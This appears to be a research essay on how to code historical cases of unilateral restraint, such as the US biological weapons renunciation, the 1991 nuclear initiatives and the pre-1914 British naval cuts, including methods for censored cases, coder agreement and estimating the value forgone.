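President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defence, such as immunisation. The country destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses. People who favour unilateral restraint have good reason to cite this case, because Nixon asked for nothing in return and the two superpowers signed a treaty banning the whole class of weapon within two and a half years.

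The United States was able to proceed with biological weapons. It had tested them extensively on land and at sea, and the army calculated that it could have mounted a large-scale attack. It also had an active rival in the Soviet Union, whose programme dated from about 1928. It is less clear whether the United States had much reason to proceed, since Nixon's advisers rated the weapons' military value as low for a country with a large nuclear arsenal. No agreement bound it at the time, because the convention was only a British draft, which the Soviet Union opposed.

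The restraint held. The convention took effect in March 1975, and under the closing rule the unilateral episode ends there.

It is hard to decide whether the Soviet Union matched the American decision. By August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that Moscow might drop its insistence on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons. In August 1971 the two governments submitted identical drafts of a biological weapons convention, which they signed in April 1972. Judged by its diplomacy, the Soviet Union had matched the American decision.

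But the Soviet Union was expanding its own programme at the same time. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the decision to the end of 1971, when the Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved the expansion. Zilinskas places it sometime between 1969 and 1971, or in about 1972, though he also mentions a top-secret edict of 1971 that gave military biotechnology high priority and set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian body that did much of the work. The two men wrote a long history of the programme together in 2012, so their accounts are not independent.

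The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight of the plants were kept ready for wartime, and Leitenberg says that together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind.

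The Soviet Union did not violate the convention until it came into force in 1975, but it had stopped matching American restraint well before then, if it ever started. A coder who looks only for treaty violations would date the failure about three years too late.

### Whether the American decision affected the Soviet one

Whether to code this case as exploitation depends on why the Soviet Union expanded its programme. Its leaders may have taken advantage of the American halt, or they may have planned to expand anyway. They may also have believed the Americans were lying about the halt, in which case they were responding to a programme that no longer existed.

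The US government gave them some grounds for that belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. According to Leitenberg, the National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year, a few months before the Central Committee's decision.

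Leitenberg's views on the effect of these messages seem to have shifted. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that he and Zilinskas thought Soviet officials had apparently increased production of an anthrax weapon because they falsely believed the Americans were doing the same. In the book, they wrote more cautiously that the false stories "may have led to" a massive expansion of the anthrax programme. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. The two positions are compatible, since a false report could lead officials to make more anthrax within a programme they wanted for other reasons.

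The evidence for the later conclusion is fairly thin. Leitenberg found no reference to the deception in Central Committee documents, but those documents date from 1986 to 1992, and there is no strong reason to expect officials then to mention a rumour from 1970. He relied mainly on interviews with former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior scientists from the Soviet programme. He also points out that Soviet intelligence never worked out where in the United States the supposed secret programme could be. This failure could have reassured Soviet leaders or convinced them that the Americans had hidden the programme well.

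Soviet distrust had other sources besides the double agent. The Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited a former American weapons laboratory in August 1972, and Zilinskas cites a reporter for *Science* who heard him complain afterwards that the visit had been superficial. The building's conversion to cancer research had hardly begun. Scientists in the Soviet programme also had to attend briefings where the KGB told them that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. But Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services knew better, because they saw the raw reports. The briefings are therefore a poor guide to what Brezhnev believed.

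The Soviet decision can also be explained without the American one. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Politburo, wanted money for molecular biology, where the Soviet Union had fallen far behind, and several former colleagues said that weapons were only his means of getting it. The General Staff liked to acquire any new technology that appeared in the West, and worried about war with China as well as with the United States. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, including lobbying by scientists, the military's desire for new technology and the good prospects of keeping the work secret, and does not list the American renunciation.

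He does suggest that Nixon's decision may have given some support to people in Moscow who wanted to stop the Soviet programme, which runs against the idea of exploitation. The sceptics in the defence ministry already thought biological weapons were useless, and their case may have been stronger once the Americans had closed a programme for lack of military value. Smirnov probably answered them by claiming that the Americans had moved the work to companies and universities, and the sceptics lost the argument.

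The best argument for exploitation is that a secret arsenal is worth more against a country that has stopped working on such weapons. Zilinskas thinks the General Staff valued weapons that its adversaries didn't know about and so couldn't defend against. But the Soviet Union would have had that advantage over any unsuspecting rival, including one with its own biological weapons. Leitenberg adds that Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, which left Europe and China as the likely targets. Soviet records of the decision are still secret, so the right code is "unknown", though the evidence favours the view that the Soviet Union carried on for its own reasons.

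### How the verdict changes

There is little sign that the renunciation delayed biological weapons worldwide. Soviet work had stagnated in the 1960s, partly because Stalin and Khrushchev had imposed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko on Soviet biology, and it sped up after the Americans stopped. Leitenberg notes that nearly every line of research in the later Soviet programme followed work already visible in the American programme before 1969. By stopping when it did, the United States may have deprived Soviet scientists of newer ideas to copy, but nobody has shown that this slowed them down. The convention may also have discouraged smaller countries from starting programmes, which had been one of Washington's worries, but that effect concerns how many countries have a weapon and would need its own code.

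| Code | On what was public in early 1975 | On what was public by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Yes, until the convention took over | Yes, until the convention took over |
| Matched | Yes | Declared, but not carried out |
| Exploited | No sign of it | Unknown |
| Delayed worldwide | Apparently | No sign of it |

Whether the Soviet Union is coded as having matched the American decision depends on the year of coding, even though the decisions in the case stay the same. In November 1970, a year after the announcement, the Soviet Union had done nothing that a coder could record as a match. In 1975 it appeared to have matched the decision completely. The code went back to "no" after the first defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme reached Britain in 1989 and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

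A reader can therefore call the renunciation a success, because the United States kept its word and got a treaty, or a failure, because its main rival secretly built the largest such programme in history. A reader can also reasonably argue that it tested nothing, because the United States gave up a weapon it hardly valued and its own agents were telling the Soviet Union that it hadn't stopped. The case doesn't show how a rival responds when a state gives up something it values and the rival believes it has done so. If the Soviet decision dates from early 1969, as Zilinskas's range allows, it came before the renunciation and can't have been a response to it, though Leitenberg's date makes this unlikely.

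Bidgood and Revill in effect code the case by its diplomatic result. They credit Nixon with helping to build momentum towards the convention, and cite the treaty as an example of a slow reciprocal response, since it was signed nearly two and a half years after his announcement. They acknowledge the treaty's weaknesses, and quote a historian's judgement that the superpowers "rushed" and "gutted" the British draft. They also report that Soviet officers would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them.

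However, they don't count the Soviet expansion in either their case study or their conclusions. They cite Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book several times, so they must have known about it. The omission barely weakens their claim that the American decision helped to produce a treaty. But it is a serious problem for treating that treaty as reciprocation, because the Soviet Union gave up only the right to acknowledge its programme. The two governments had also removed the British draft's provisions for on-site verification, which made the programme easier to hide.

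### Restraint that is still running

The verdict on biological weapons changed long after the events because of new evidence. Other cases are censored, meaning that they haven't ended yet. Russia's moratorium on intermediate-range missiles shows how such cases affect a count.

The United States announced in February 2019 that it would withdraw from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had banned a class of ground-launched missiles. The next day Vladimir Putin said that Russia would not deploy such missiles anywhere until American ones appeared in the same region. According to Dmitry Stefanovich's annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Putin wrote to several dozen governments about the offer in September 2019 and updated it in October 2020 with a proposal for mutual inspections. The United States showed no interest in discussing the offer until early 2022, and meanwhile tested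 and temporarily deployed missiles of the class the treaty had banned. Russia declared the moratorium over in August 2025.

A researcher counting cases at the end of 2022 should have recorded Russia's pledge, which it had not renounced, as "still running after three years and ten months". Recording it as restraint that held would have been a mistake, because the pledge ended in 2025. Leaving it out as unfinished would have discarded the information that it had lasted that long. The correct entry today is that it ended after six and a half years.

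To calculate a rate, a researcher has to combine finished and unfinished episodes, and how they treat the unfinished ones can change the answer a good deal. Suppose a researcher has five episodes and wants the share that last at least five years. Three ended after two, four and six years. Two are still running, one after three years and the other after ten. If the researcher drops the unfinished episodes, one of the remaining three lasted five years, or 33 percent. Counting both unfinished episodes as restraint that held gives three in five, or 60 percent.

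Medical statisticians face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They usually use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which includes each case for as long as it has been observed. In this example, one of the five episodes ends at two years, so four-fifths survive. The episode that has been running for three years leaves the calculation at that point, and three remain. One of those ends at four years, so two-thirds of them survive. The estimated share of episodes that last beyond four years is therefore four-fifths times two-thirds, or 53 percent. The method assumes that unfinished episodes are as likely to last as others of the same age. That assumption is questionable for restraint, because governments may abandon their pledges together when relations between them worsen.

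Several episodes of restraint are not over, so citing them as restraint that lasted is a forecast. The United States pledged in 2022 not to carry out destructive tests of missiles against satellites, and by early 2026 no other major space power had followed. India and Pakistan have each refrained from nuclear tests since 1998 without a treaty.

The Russian case also shows that an end date can depend on definitions. Russia fired an intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, in combat in November 2024. Stefanovich doesn't count this as a deployment, which he dates to December 2025, in Belarus. A coder who thinks that firing a missile breaks a promise not to deploy it would end the episode in 2024. NATO had accused Russia of breaking the old treaty even before the moratorium began. Stefanovich says that Russia made no deployments of any meaningful scale between 2019 and mid-2025, but he gives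 no independent source. A coder who believes NATO may decide that the restraint never fully held.

Stefanovich sees some benefit in the moratorium but acknowledges that some might call it a failure, since Europe appears to have entered the early stages of a missile race. Others would say that Russia simply lacked the industrial capacity to build the missiles. If so, the moratorium shouldn't be counted as a case of restraint.

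### Two coders and a fixed date

Coders have enough discretion over when a case ends to make restraint look effective or ineffective. It looks effective if the biological weapons case ends in 1972 and the Russian one in 2024, but ineffective if they end in 1992 and 2025. Coders can choose the dates that suit their view without misstating a fact, and may not realise they are doing so.

A fixed cut-off removes that freedom, but using a single calendar date for all cases will make the older ones look worse. Restraint that began in 1969 has had half a century to break down, while restraint that began in 2022 has had only a few years. It also helps to record the status of every episode at set intervals, say five and twenty years after the decision. The Russian moratorium was still holding at five years, and its twenty-year entry cannot be filled in until 2039.

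The scheme also needs a cutoff date for evidence, separate from the date for events. Asking what the Soviet Union was doing in 1974 gives opposite answers depending on whether one uses only what was public that year or everything published since. The later evidence is better for studying what restraint achieves, but a study of what a government could have known when it decided whether to trust a rival needs the earlier evidence.

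The second safeguard is to have two people code every case independently, using the same written rules and the same sources. The sources need to be the same because someone who had read only Bidgood and Revill on the 1969 decision would disagree about matching with someone who had read only Leitenberg, however clear the rules were. Ideally, one person would judge the entry conditions without knowing how the episode ended, since a coder who knows that a restraint failed may be tempted to decide it was never a serious case. This is impossible for famous episodes, but for obscure ones an assistant could prepare a file that stops on the day of the decision.

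Raw agreement between two coders can be deceptive. Suppose they judge forty episodes as matched or unmatched, and agree on thirty, or 75 percent. If each of them calls 80 percent of the episodes unmatched, they would agree on 68 percent by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures how far they beat chance as a share of how far they could have beaten it:

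kappa = (0.75 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.22

On this scale 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the coders have done little better than guess, and any rate of matching calculated from their codes would be unreliable. Kappa is best calculated separately for each code, since coders will probably agree most often on whether restraint held, which depends largely on public acts, and least often on whether a rival exploited it, which depends on motive. Where they disagree, publishing both answers is more useful than making them settle on one, because readers can then see how much the total depends on the disputed cases.

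Independent coders guard against wishful reading, but they can't make up for missing evidence. Two careful coders judging the biological weapons case in early 1975 would very likely have agreed that the Soviet Union had matched the American decision, and both would have been wrong. For technologies that a state can hide, a recent case coded "matched" deserves less confidence than an old one, and coders need to revisit these cases when archives open or somebody defects.

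## Judging how much was given up

An actor that gives up nothing can score perfectly on a coding scheme, because its promise is easy to keep and its rival may find the same promise just as easy. Sceptics suspect that the famous successes are all of this kind. If so, they are weak evidence about restraint over a technology that everybody wants. Testing this requires estimating the value of what was given up in each case, which is harder than recording what the actor and its rival did.

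### The same dispute about treaties

Political scientists had a similar argument in the 1990s about why states keep to treaties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, were answering scholars they called the managerial school, who had found that states usually comply with their treaties even though other states seldom punish violations. Those scholars concluded that punishment matters little. They thought most violations came from vague wording, weak administration or sudden economic change, and could be fixed through negotiation and technical help. Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high, but thought this might show only that treaties required little of states.

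They compared the problem to judging school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether a 75 percent cut in rehearsals has done any harm, so she attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments also choose which treaties to negotiate, and they rarely spend years on one that they expect everyone to break.

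To judge how much states gave up by keeping a treaty, we need to know how much it demanded of them. Downs and colleagues propose measuring a treaty's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe that, so Downs and colleagues suggest two rough substitutes, either the situation on the day of signing or the trend of the years before it.

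By this measure, the main Cold War agreements on strategic arms were shallow. The interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers when the United States had none under construction, and it let the Soviet Union finish the ones it was building. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Both countries could comply while building much of what they had planned. Downs and colleagues make a similar point about the Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-damaging chemicals, noting that most of the cuts in emissions came before countries had ratified the treaty.

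Treaties that required more had more trouble with compliance, or came with penalties. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was unusually ambitious, and its signatories broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and Japan cheated systematically and often in secret. When trade negotiators agreed to cut trade barriers much more deeply in the 1990s, they also made it far easier for a wronged country to retaliate.

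A simple model of tariffs shows why deeper cuts and harsher punishments might go together. In the model, two countries each charge a 100 percent tariff and consider cutting it by the same amount. Both gain if both comply, but each would gain more for a while by cheating while the other complied. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from complying, so a stronger threat is needed to deter cheating. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if the victim of cheating would suspend cooperation for two periods. Even the threat of never cooperating again can support a cut of at most about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper cuts would still require stronger threats if the figures were different.

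The managerial school has some good replies. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a whole class of weapons, and the 1991 START treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, yet neither provided for penalties. Downs and colleagues concede that such agreements exist but question how deep these two were, because the arms build-up used as the comparison was the work of a political system that had since disappeared. Nobody, they write, would judge NATO's achievements by comparing Germany's behaviour during the war with its behaviour afterwards. This is a reasonable answer for START, signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, but it works less well for the missile treaty, signed four years before the dissolution.

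They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. If that is right, keeping a restraint can mean giving up much less once a good substitute arrives, even if nobody has changed their mind about the restraint.

Downs and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading statistic about compliance doesn't establish that punishment is necessary. Similarly, a list of successes where little was at stake doesn't show that restraint fails when much is at stake, only that the list hasn't tested it. Anyone who claims that restraint succeeds only when little is at stake needs to produce cases where much was at stake and restraint failed.

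The selection problem is probably worse for unilateral restraint than for treaties. Parties to a treaty have to bargain, and each will push the other to give up something that matters. An actor holding back alone chooses the technology, the date and the terms, so it can give up whatever it values least.

### Estimating the value from documents of the time

The headline value of a technology nearly always exceeds what the decision-maker gave up. A rough formula shows why:

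value forgone = (advantage over the best substitute × chance of success × share the decision-maker captures) − cost still to be paid

Suppose officials think a new missile would be worth $10 billion to their country. Existing bombers can do most of the same job, so the missile would add only $2 billion. It has an even chance of working, so the expected gain is $1 billion, and finishing it would cost another $0.6 billion. A government that counts the whole gain as its own gives up $0.4 billion by cancelling. A ministry that would pay the full cost but get only half the gain would lose $0.1 billion by going ahead, so it gives up nothing by cancelling.

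Historians will seldom find all these numbers, but papers written before the decision usually contain evidence on each of them. Money already spent is the easiest figure to find and to misread. It is not part of the value forgone, because it is gone whatever the government decides, but it does show that somebody once thought the project worthwhile. The spending planned for later years in the last budget before the cancellation is a better guide to what officials expected.

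Who argued for continuing is also evidence of how much was given up. An office whose budget depends on a project will nearly always defend it, so its objections are weak evidence that the project was valuable. Objections from people with no stake in the project are stronger evidence. If the service that would have operated a weapon did not argue for it, the weapon was probably worth little.

A rival's spending is imperfect evidence of what informed people elsewhere thought the technology was worth, because the rival may have had different needs or a more powerful lobby. American advisers thought biological weapons had little value in 1969, but the Soviet Union soon spent heavily on them.

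Memoirs are a poor source on how much was given up and who stood to gain, because a leader may later exaggerate the sacrifice to look noble or play it down to look shrewd.

### What each side gave up in 1991

The 1991 nuclear initiatives are a good test case because records survive from both capitals and the main rival responded within days. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, puts the number of tactical weapons withdrawn at perhaps 17,000 and describes the cuts as the deepest ever made in nuclear arsenals. That number doesn't show how much either side wanted to keep the weapons.

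Many of the American weapons had lost their purpose, since they were short-range arms intended largely for a war in Europe against the Warsaw Pact, which dissolved in July 1991. Bidgood and Revill report that the United States had dropped its plans to modernise nuclear artillery shells and tactical ballistic missiles before President Bush began work on his proposal. Precision conventional weapons had just proved effective in the Gulf War and could do some of the same work. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, thought one of the cancelled air-launched missiles was "a terrible program", and some in the navy were interested in taking nuclear cruise missiles off surface ships.

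Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, and his staff disagreed. They considered short-range weapons based abroad essential for reassuring allies and deterring attacks on them. Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that civilians in Cheney's department insisted on keeping a significant portion of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage. The government did not decide to retire them until 2010.

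Bush also gave up some weapons that were still in development. He cancelled a large missile that would have travelled by rail and a small mobile one, which were two of the four strategic modernisation programmes the United States had left in March 1990. A coder should look up the planned spending on both before rating the whole package as a small sacrifice.

Bush also expected some gains to offset these losses. The federal deficit had reached $200 billion, and he had asked his advisers whether any military changes could save money. The failed coup in Moscow that August had also left American officials worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. If an American gesture led the Soviet Union to lock up or dismantle its tactical warheads, the United States would be safer. Bush was willing to proceed without a Soviet response, but he plainly hoped for one.

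Sokov and Potter find that Moscow's reasons for accepting the American offer closely matched Washington's reasons for making it. A Soviet official estimated on 16 October 1991 that the cuts would save about 11 billion roubles, a significant part of the military budget. The estimate came eleven days after Mikhail Gorbachev announced the cuts, so it may have been a justification more than a reason. Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, recorded that many senior officials doubted the offer was genuine and had to be persuaded. Since the Soviet Union shared Washington's motives, it might have made some of these cuts anyway as its economy collapsed.

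Comparing the items within the package is more informative than rating it as a whole. Both sides gave up nuclear artillery shells and took tactical weapons off their ships. Weapons with a powerful defender tended to survive. Soviet leaders considered scrapping their entire bomber force, which would have saved more money, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, refused. The Pentagon kept its stored cruise missile warheads. Bush had asked Moscow to stop developing land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but Gorbachev's list of measures included no such promise.

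This is roughly what we would expect if the argument about shallow treaties were right, except for the mobile missiles. After Bush cancelled his two mobile missile programmes, Gorbachev stopped work on a small mobile missile, froze the number of rail-based launchers and halted their modernisation. So the two sides matched each other on some weapons that both had been paying to develop, though perhaps neither could have afforded them for long.

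### Whether Russia kept its side

Doubts about Russian implementation began early. In *Lopsided Arms Control*, Gottemoeller (2000) described an acquaintance from the Russian navy telling her in Moscow that the navy had taken the warheads off its ships but still judged captains by how well their sailors could handle nuclear weapons. She replied that the United States had dropped such training to save money, and he didn't believe her, because in his navy only a treaty could change the rules. One conversation is weak evidence about a whole navy. But the initiatives had set no standards for implementation and provided for no inspections, so each side could decide for itself what its promise required. Gottemoeller pointed out that the United States had not achieved its goal of ending nuclear capability on those ships.

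The State Department's later finding that Russia had kept nuclear warheads for its ground forces, despite promising to eliminate them, is more serious. Russia also had a growing reason to want such weapons. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, think that Russia's nuclear modernisation is partly meant to make up for inferior conventional forces. The United States could give up its tactical weapons because its conventional forces had improved, while Russia was in nearly the opposite position after 1991. Although the two countries had made similar promises, keeping them came to require a much greater military sacrifice from Russia.

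Most of the reduction has nevertheless lasted. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,794 non-strategic warheads, which include tactical weapons, and see no sign that it normally keeps them mounted on their launchers. The American government estimates 1,000 to 2,000, down from 2,000 to 4,000 some fifteen years ago. Five years ago, American commanders predicted a significant increase, but it hasn't happened. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a 2026 State Department report that found no indications so far of a large-scale increase. All these figures are uncertain because nearly all the launchers can also carry conventional weapons, so analysts can't count warheads by counting launchers.

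A fair entry for 1991 would therefore list the value given up as low for most of the American weapons and unknown for the mobile missiles. Russia partly broke its promise when keeping it required a significant sacrifice.

### Three refusals worth billions

The 1991 initiatives can't show what happens when a great deal is at stake. The three cases that Jeffrey Heninger investigated for AI Impacts come closer: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials. The AI Impacts summary estimates the value at stake across them at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, compared with annual global defence spending of about $2 trillion.

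The estimated benefit of geoengineering is so much larger than its cost that even a small share of the benefit would tempt a government. A country that captured 1 percent of the benefit would gain $10 billion to $100 billion a year, while the whole scheme would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If the estimates are right and other countries didn't retaliate, the country would at worst break even.

But a government that waits gives up much less than these figures suggest. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth takes effect within months to years, and the damage from global warming is not yet very high, so AI Impacts is not surprised that nobody has done it. So far people have mainly forgone research, which climate scientists and campaign groups have largely prevented. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on the subject, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in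 two years, which is some evidence that researchers were tempted.

AI Impacts estimates that restrictions on nuclear power have sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars a year and caused thousands of deaths a year, and that safety rules have made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Replacing coal with nuclear power in the United States could save tens of billions of dollars a year, some of which would go to power companies and their customers. Much of the remaining benefit would be better public health, which no company can charge for.

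In the third case, deliberately infecting volunteers might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier. AI Impacts estimates the gain at many thousands of lives and billions or trillions of dollars. Doctors already knew how to run such trials, having carried out at least 60 between 1970 and 2018. Yet the first one for a covid vaccine took place only after several vaccines had been approved through ordinary trials.

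AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear whether anybody could have collected these gains, and the doubt is strongest for the vaccine makers. They spend billions of dollars a year on trials, so a quicker method would have had some appeal. But a company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would have lost its standing with doctors, and possibly its business. Regulators and ethics boards made the decision, and the vaccine makers obeyed it.

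AI Impacts notes that regulators get blamed if they approve something that goes wrong, get little credit if it goes well, and aren't punished for turning down something good. Such an official could refuse a trillion-dollar benefit without feeling tempted. A health minister may be different. Governments pay for public benefits, for example by subsidising solar panels and obesity research, so some of them must count a gain to the public as a gain to themselves. How far these cases count as giving up something valuable depends on which official made the decision. AI Impacts also thinks the value of AI will be easier for its developers to capture than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering.

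### Why abandoned technologies look cheap

Even a careful coder can underestimate the value forgone, because abandoned technologies tend to look worthless afterwards. The engineers move to other projects and the planned uses never arrive. The people who made the decision also have good reason to say that nothing was lost. The American defence secretary was still defending short-range nuclear weapons in 1991, though nuclear artillery shells may now look like relics that any sensible army would discard. A coder who relied on later opinion would rate almost every successful restraint as a small sacrifice, and would then find that restraint succeeds only when little is given up.

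Hindsight can also inflate the value of what was given up. A month's head start on a covid vaccine looks very valuable now because the vaccines worked. In early 2020 nobody knew which candidates would succeed, and a challenge trial might only have shown sooner that a candidate didn't work.

A separate problem is that restraint can itself make a technology worse. Many products get cheaper by a roughly constant fraction each time the total number built doubles:

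cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − fraction saved per doubling)ⁿ

Suppose a new kind of power plant costs 100 at first, and each doubling of the total number built cuts the cost by 20 percent. After five doublings, it costs 33. If opponents halt construction after two doublings, the cost stays at 64. An older kind of plant that costs 50 will then look like the better choice, and a historian may conclude that the opponents gave up nothing of value. Without the halt, the new plant would have become a third cheaper than the older one.

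Something like this happened to nuclear power. According to AI Impacts, its costs fell in the usual way at first. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition raised construction costs and reduced the number of plants built, which also slowed engineers' progress in learning to build them cheaply and safely. Nuclear power now can't compete on price in many places. Geoengineering may be stuck in a similar loop. Opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown the technology to be safe, but showing that would require experiments.

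A coder should estimate the value of the technology given up as of the date of the first decision. The government that imposed a ban may have given up a cheap technology that was improving fast, while a later government that reaffirms the ban gives up an expensive, half-developed one. But coders shouldn't assume that costs would have kept falling. Some technologies stall for reasons unrelated to opposition, and forecasts from the time often came from people selling the technology.

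### Value set against outcome

The table sorts the cases by what the actor gave up and what its main rival did. It omits challenge trials because they involve no obvious rival. Geoengineering fits only loosely because many countries have held back and no single one is clearly the actor.

| Value forgone | Main rival also held back | Main rival carried on | Main rival exploited the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
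| Small for the actor | Most of the 1991 nuclear initiatives, until Russia's partial lapse | American renunciation of biological weapons | None |
| Large for society, unclear for the actor | Geoengineering, so far | Italy's ban on nuclear power, if France counts as a rival | None |
| Disputed or not yet measured | The mobile missiles halted in 1991 | Soviet nuclear test moratorium of 1985 | American limit on Minuteman silos, in Richard Perle's account |
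| Large for the actor | None | None | None |

No cell has more than one entry, so moving a single case could change the pattern. The column for exploitation depends on one former official's interpretation of Soviet planning. The bottom row, which matters most to the sceptics' objection, is empty. That may be because states and firms rarely give up things they badly want, or because those that did and suffered for it have dropped out of the lists. Governments that abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are the most promising candidates for that row.

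The top row counts against the version of the objection that says low stakes are enough to make restraint succeed. If they were, the Soviet Union should have followed the United States in giving up biological weapons, but it expanded its programme instead. How much the restrainer gives up is a separate quantity from how much its rival would have to give up, and a table that recorded both would have even more empty cells.

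## Finding restraint that was exploited or forgotten

The cases collected so far include one doubtful example of exploited restraint, and none in which an actor clearly gave up a great deal. Writers who were collecting successes had little reason to look for either kind. Finding them means starting with other records, such as rejected budgets, the files of cancelled programmes, the memoirs of officials who lost the argument, the rival's own archives, and the registers of firms that closed. Each source reveals some kinds of missing cases but omits others.

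### Britain's missing battleships

One episode in Britain's naval budgeting before the First World War at first looks like exploited restraint. The Royal Navy had pioneered a new type of battleship, the dreadnought, and the Liberal government inherited naval plans for 1906 that proposed starting four large ships of this type. In July its spokesman, Edmund Robertson, told the House of Commons that it would start only three. According to Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1906-7*, the official record of the debate, the Admiralty also cut new ocean-going destroyers from five to two and submarines from twelve to eight. These changes reduced the full cost of the programme from about £9.3 million to £6.8 million.

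The plan for the following year included an offer to other countries. Britain would provide for two large ships instead of four, and would add a third only if proposals to reduce armaments failed at the peace conference at The Hague. Work would begin late in the year, which Robertson said would show the conference Britain's good faith.

Germany declined to take part in that discussion. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1907) reported that on 30 April 1907 the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told the German parliament that his government recognised the good intentions behind the proposal but had been unable to find a formula. Six days later an MP asked the prime minister, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, whether he would now go ahead with the third ship. Hansard (1907) records that he was not prepared to say. In late August a minister still thought it too early to judge the results of the conference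 (Hansard, 1907). The delegates at The Hague agreed only that governments should go back to studying the question.

Meanwhile Germany was building faster. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) describes a 1906 German navy bill that provided for three large ships a year and a 1908 bill that raised the rate to four for the next four years. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, said in December 1907 that he had no complaint about the German programme. But he warned in a speech that Britain could not continue its reductions if its neighbours spent much more on their navies (The Spectator, 1907).

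In March 1909 Arthur Lee moved the opposition's vote of censure, arguing that Britain would have had four more dreadnoughts if the government had kept to the plan it inherited. His speech, in Hansard's *Vote of Censure*, also describes unused armour capacity, which the shipbuilding totals leave out. At the government's request, British firms had expanded their plant until they could make 45,000 tons of armour a year. The government then ordered 550 tons in 1907 and 13,915 tons in 1908, about a sixth of what the plant could have produced over the two years. Leaving factories idle for long enough may make it harder for a country to start building again.

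### Whether Germany took advantage

Britain slowed down and Germany sped up, but the first German bill cannot have been a response to the British cut. Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, needed a new law by 1906 because under the existing one Germany would start only two large ships a year. The historian Ivo Nikolai Lambi writes that Tirpitz said as early as 1901–02 that he intended to introduce a new bill, and that his office approved a minimum request in February 1905. In March 1906, four months before Robertson's announcement, an MP had already asked about Germany's decision to enlarge its navy (Hansard 1906). The MP thought Germany was following Britain's example, so if anything he was blaming British building.

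The 1908 bill did come after the cut, so exploitation is possible there. Tirpitz's own papers are a sensible place to look for evidence. *The Novelle of 1908* (Steinberg, 1971), a history of that bill, cites a file on the development of the navy that includes a June 1906 letter to Tirpitz and secret notes he wrote between July and September. A researcher would want to know whether Tirpitz's plans changed once he heard what Robertson had said. Such papers can be hard to reach. When Steinberg used them, they were in the Bavarian village of Irschenhausen, and he needed permission from Wolfgang von Tirpitz.

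In October 1907, the British naval attaché in Berlin, Captain Dumas, began to hear rumours of a further German increase (Seligmann 2024, *The Rivalry Deepens*). Attaché reports can show what London knew and when, which matters for judging the British decision. They are less help in explaining Germany's decision, because a rumour about its plans doesn't explain why it made them.

On present evidence, Germany is better described as indifferent to British restraint than as exploiting it. The article in 1914-1918-online describes the German build-up as a methodical programme dating from the navy laws of 1898 and 1900 that aimed for two capital ships for every three of Britain's. Germany therefore had reason to build more whatever Britain did. Lee had a strong motive to accuse Germany of taking advantage, but he told the Commons that it had acted strictly within its rights and that any grievance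 was against the British government.

How much Britain gave up is also uncertain. Robertson said the navy's professional heads, the Sea Lords, had recommended the cuts and considered British strength "overwhelming". He also said there was reason to believe foreign navies had progressed less than the Admiralty expected when it drew up the original programme. If so, Britain was partly matching a slowdown abroad. Lee replied that the Sea Lords had to adapt their advice to political needs, and would object openly only if a change seemed disastrous enough to resign over.

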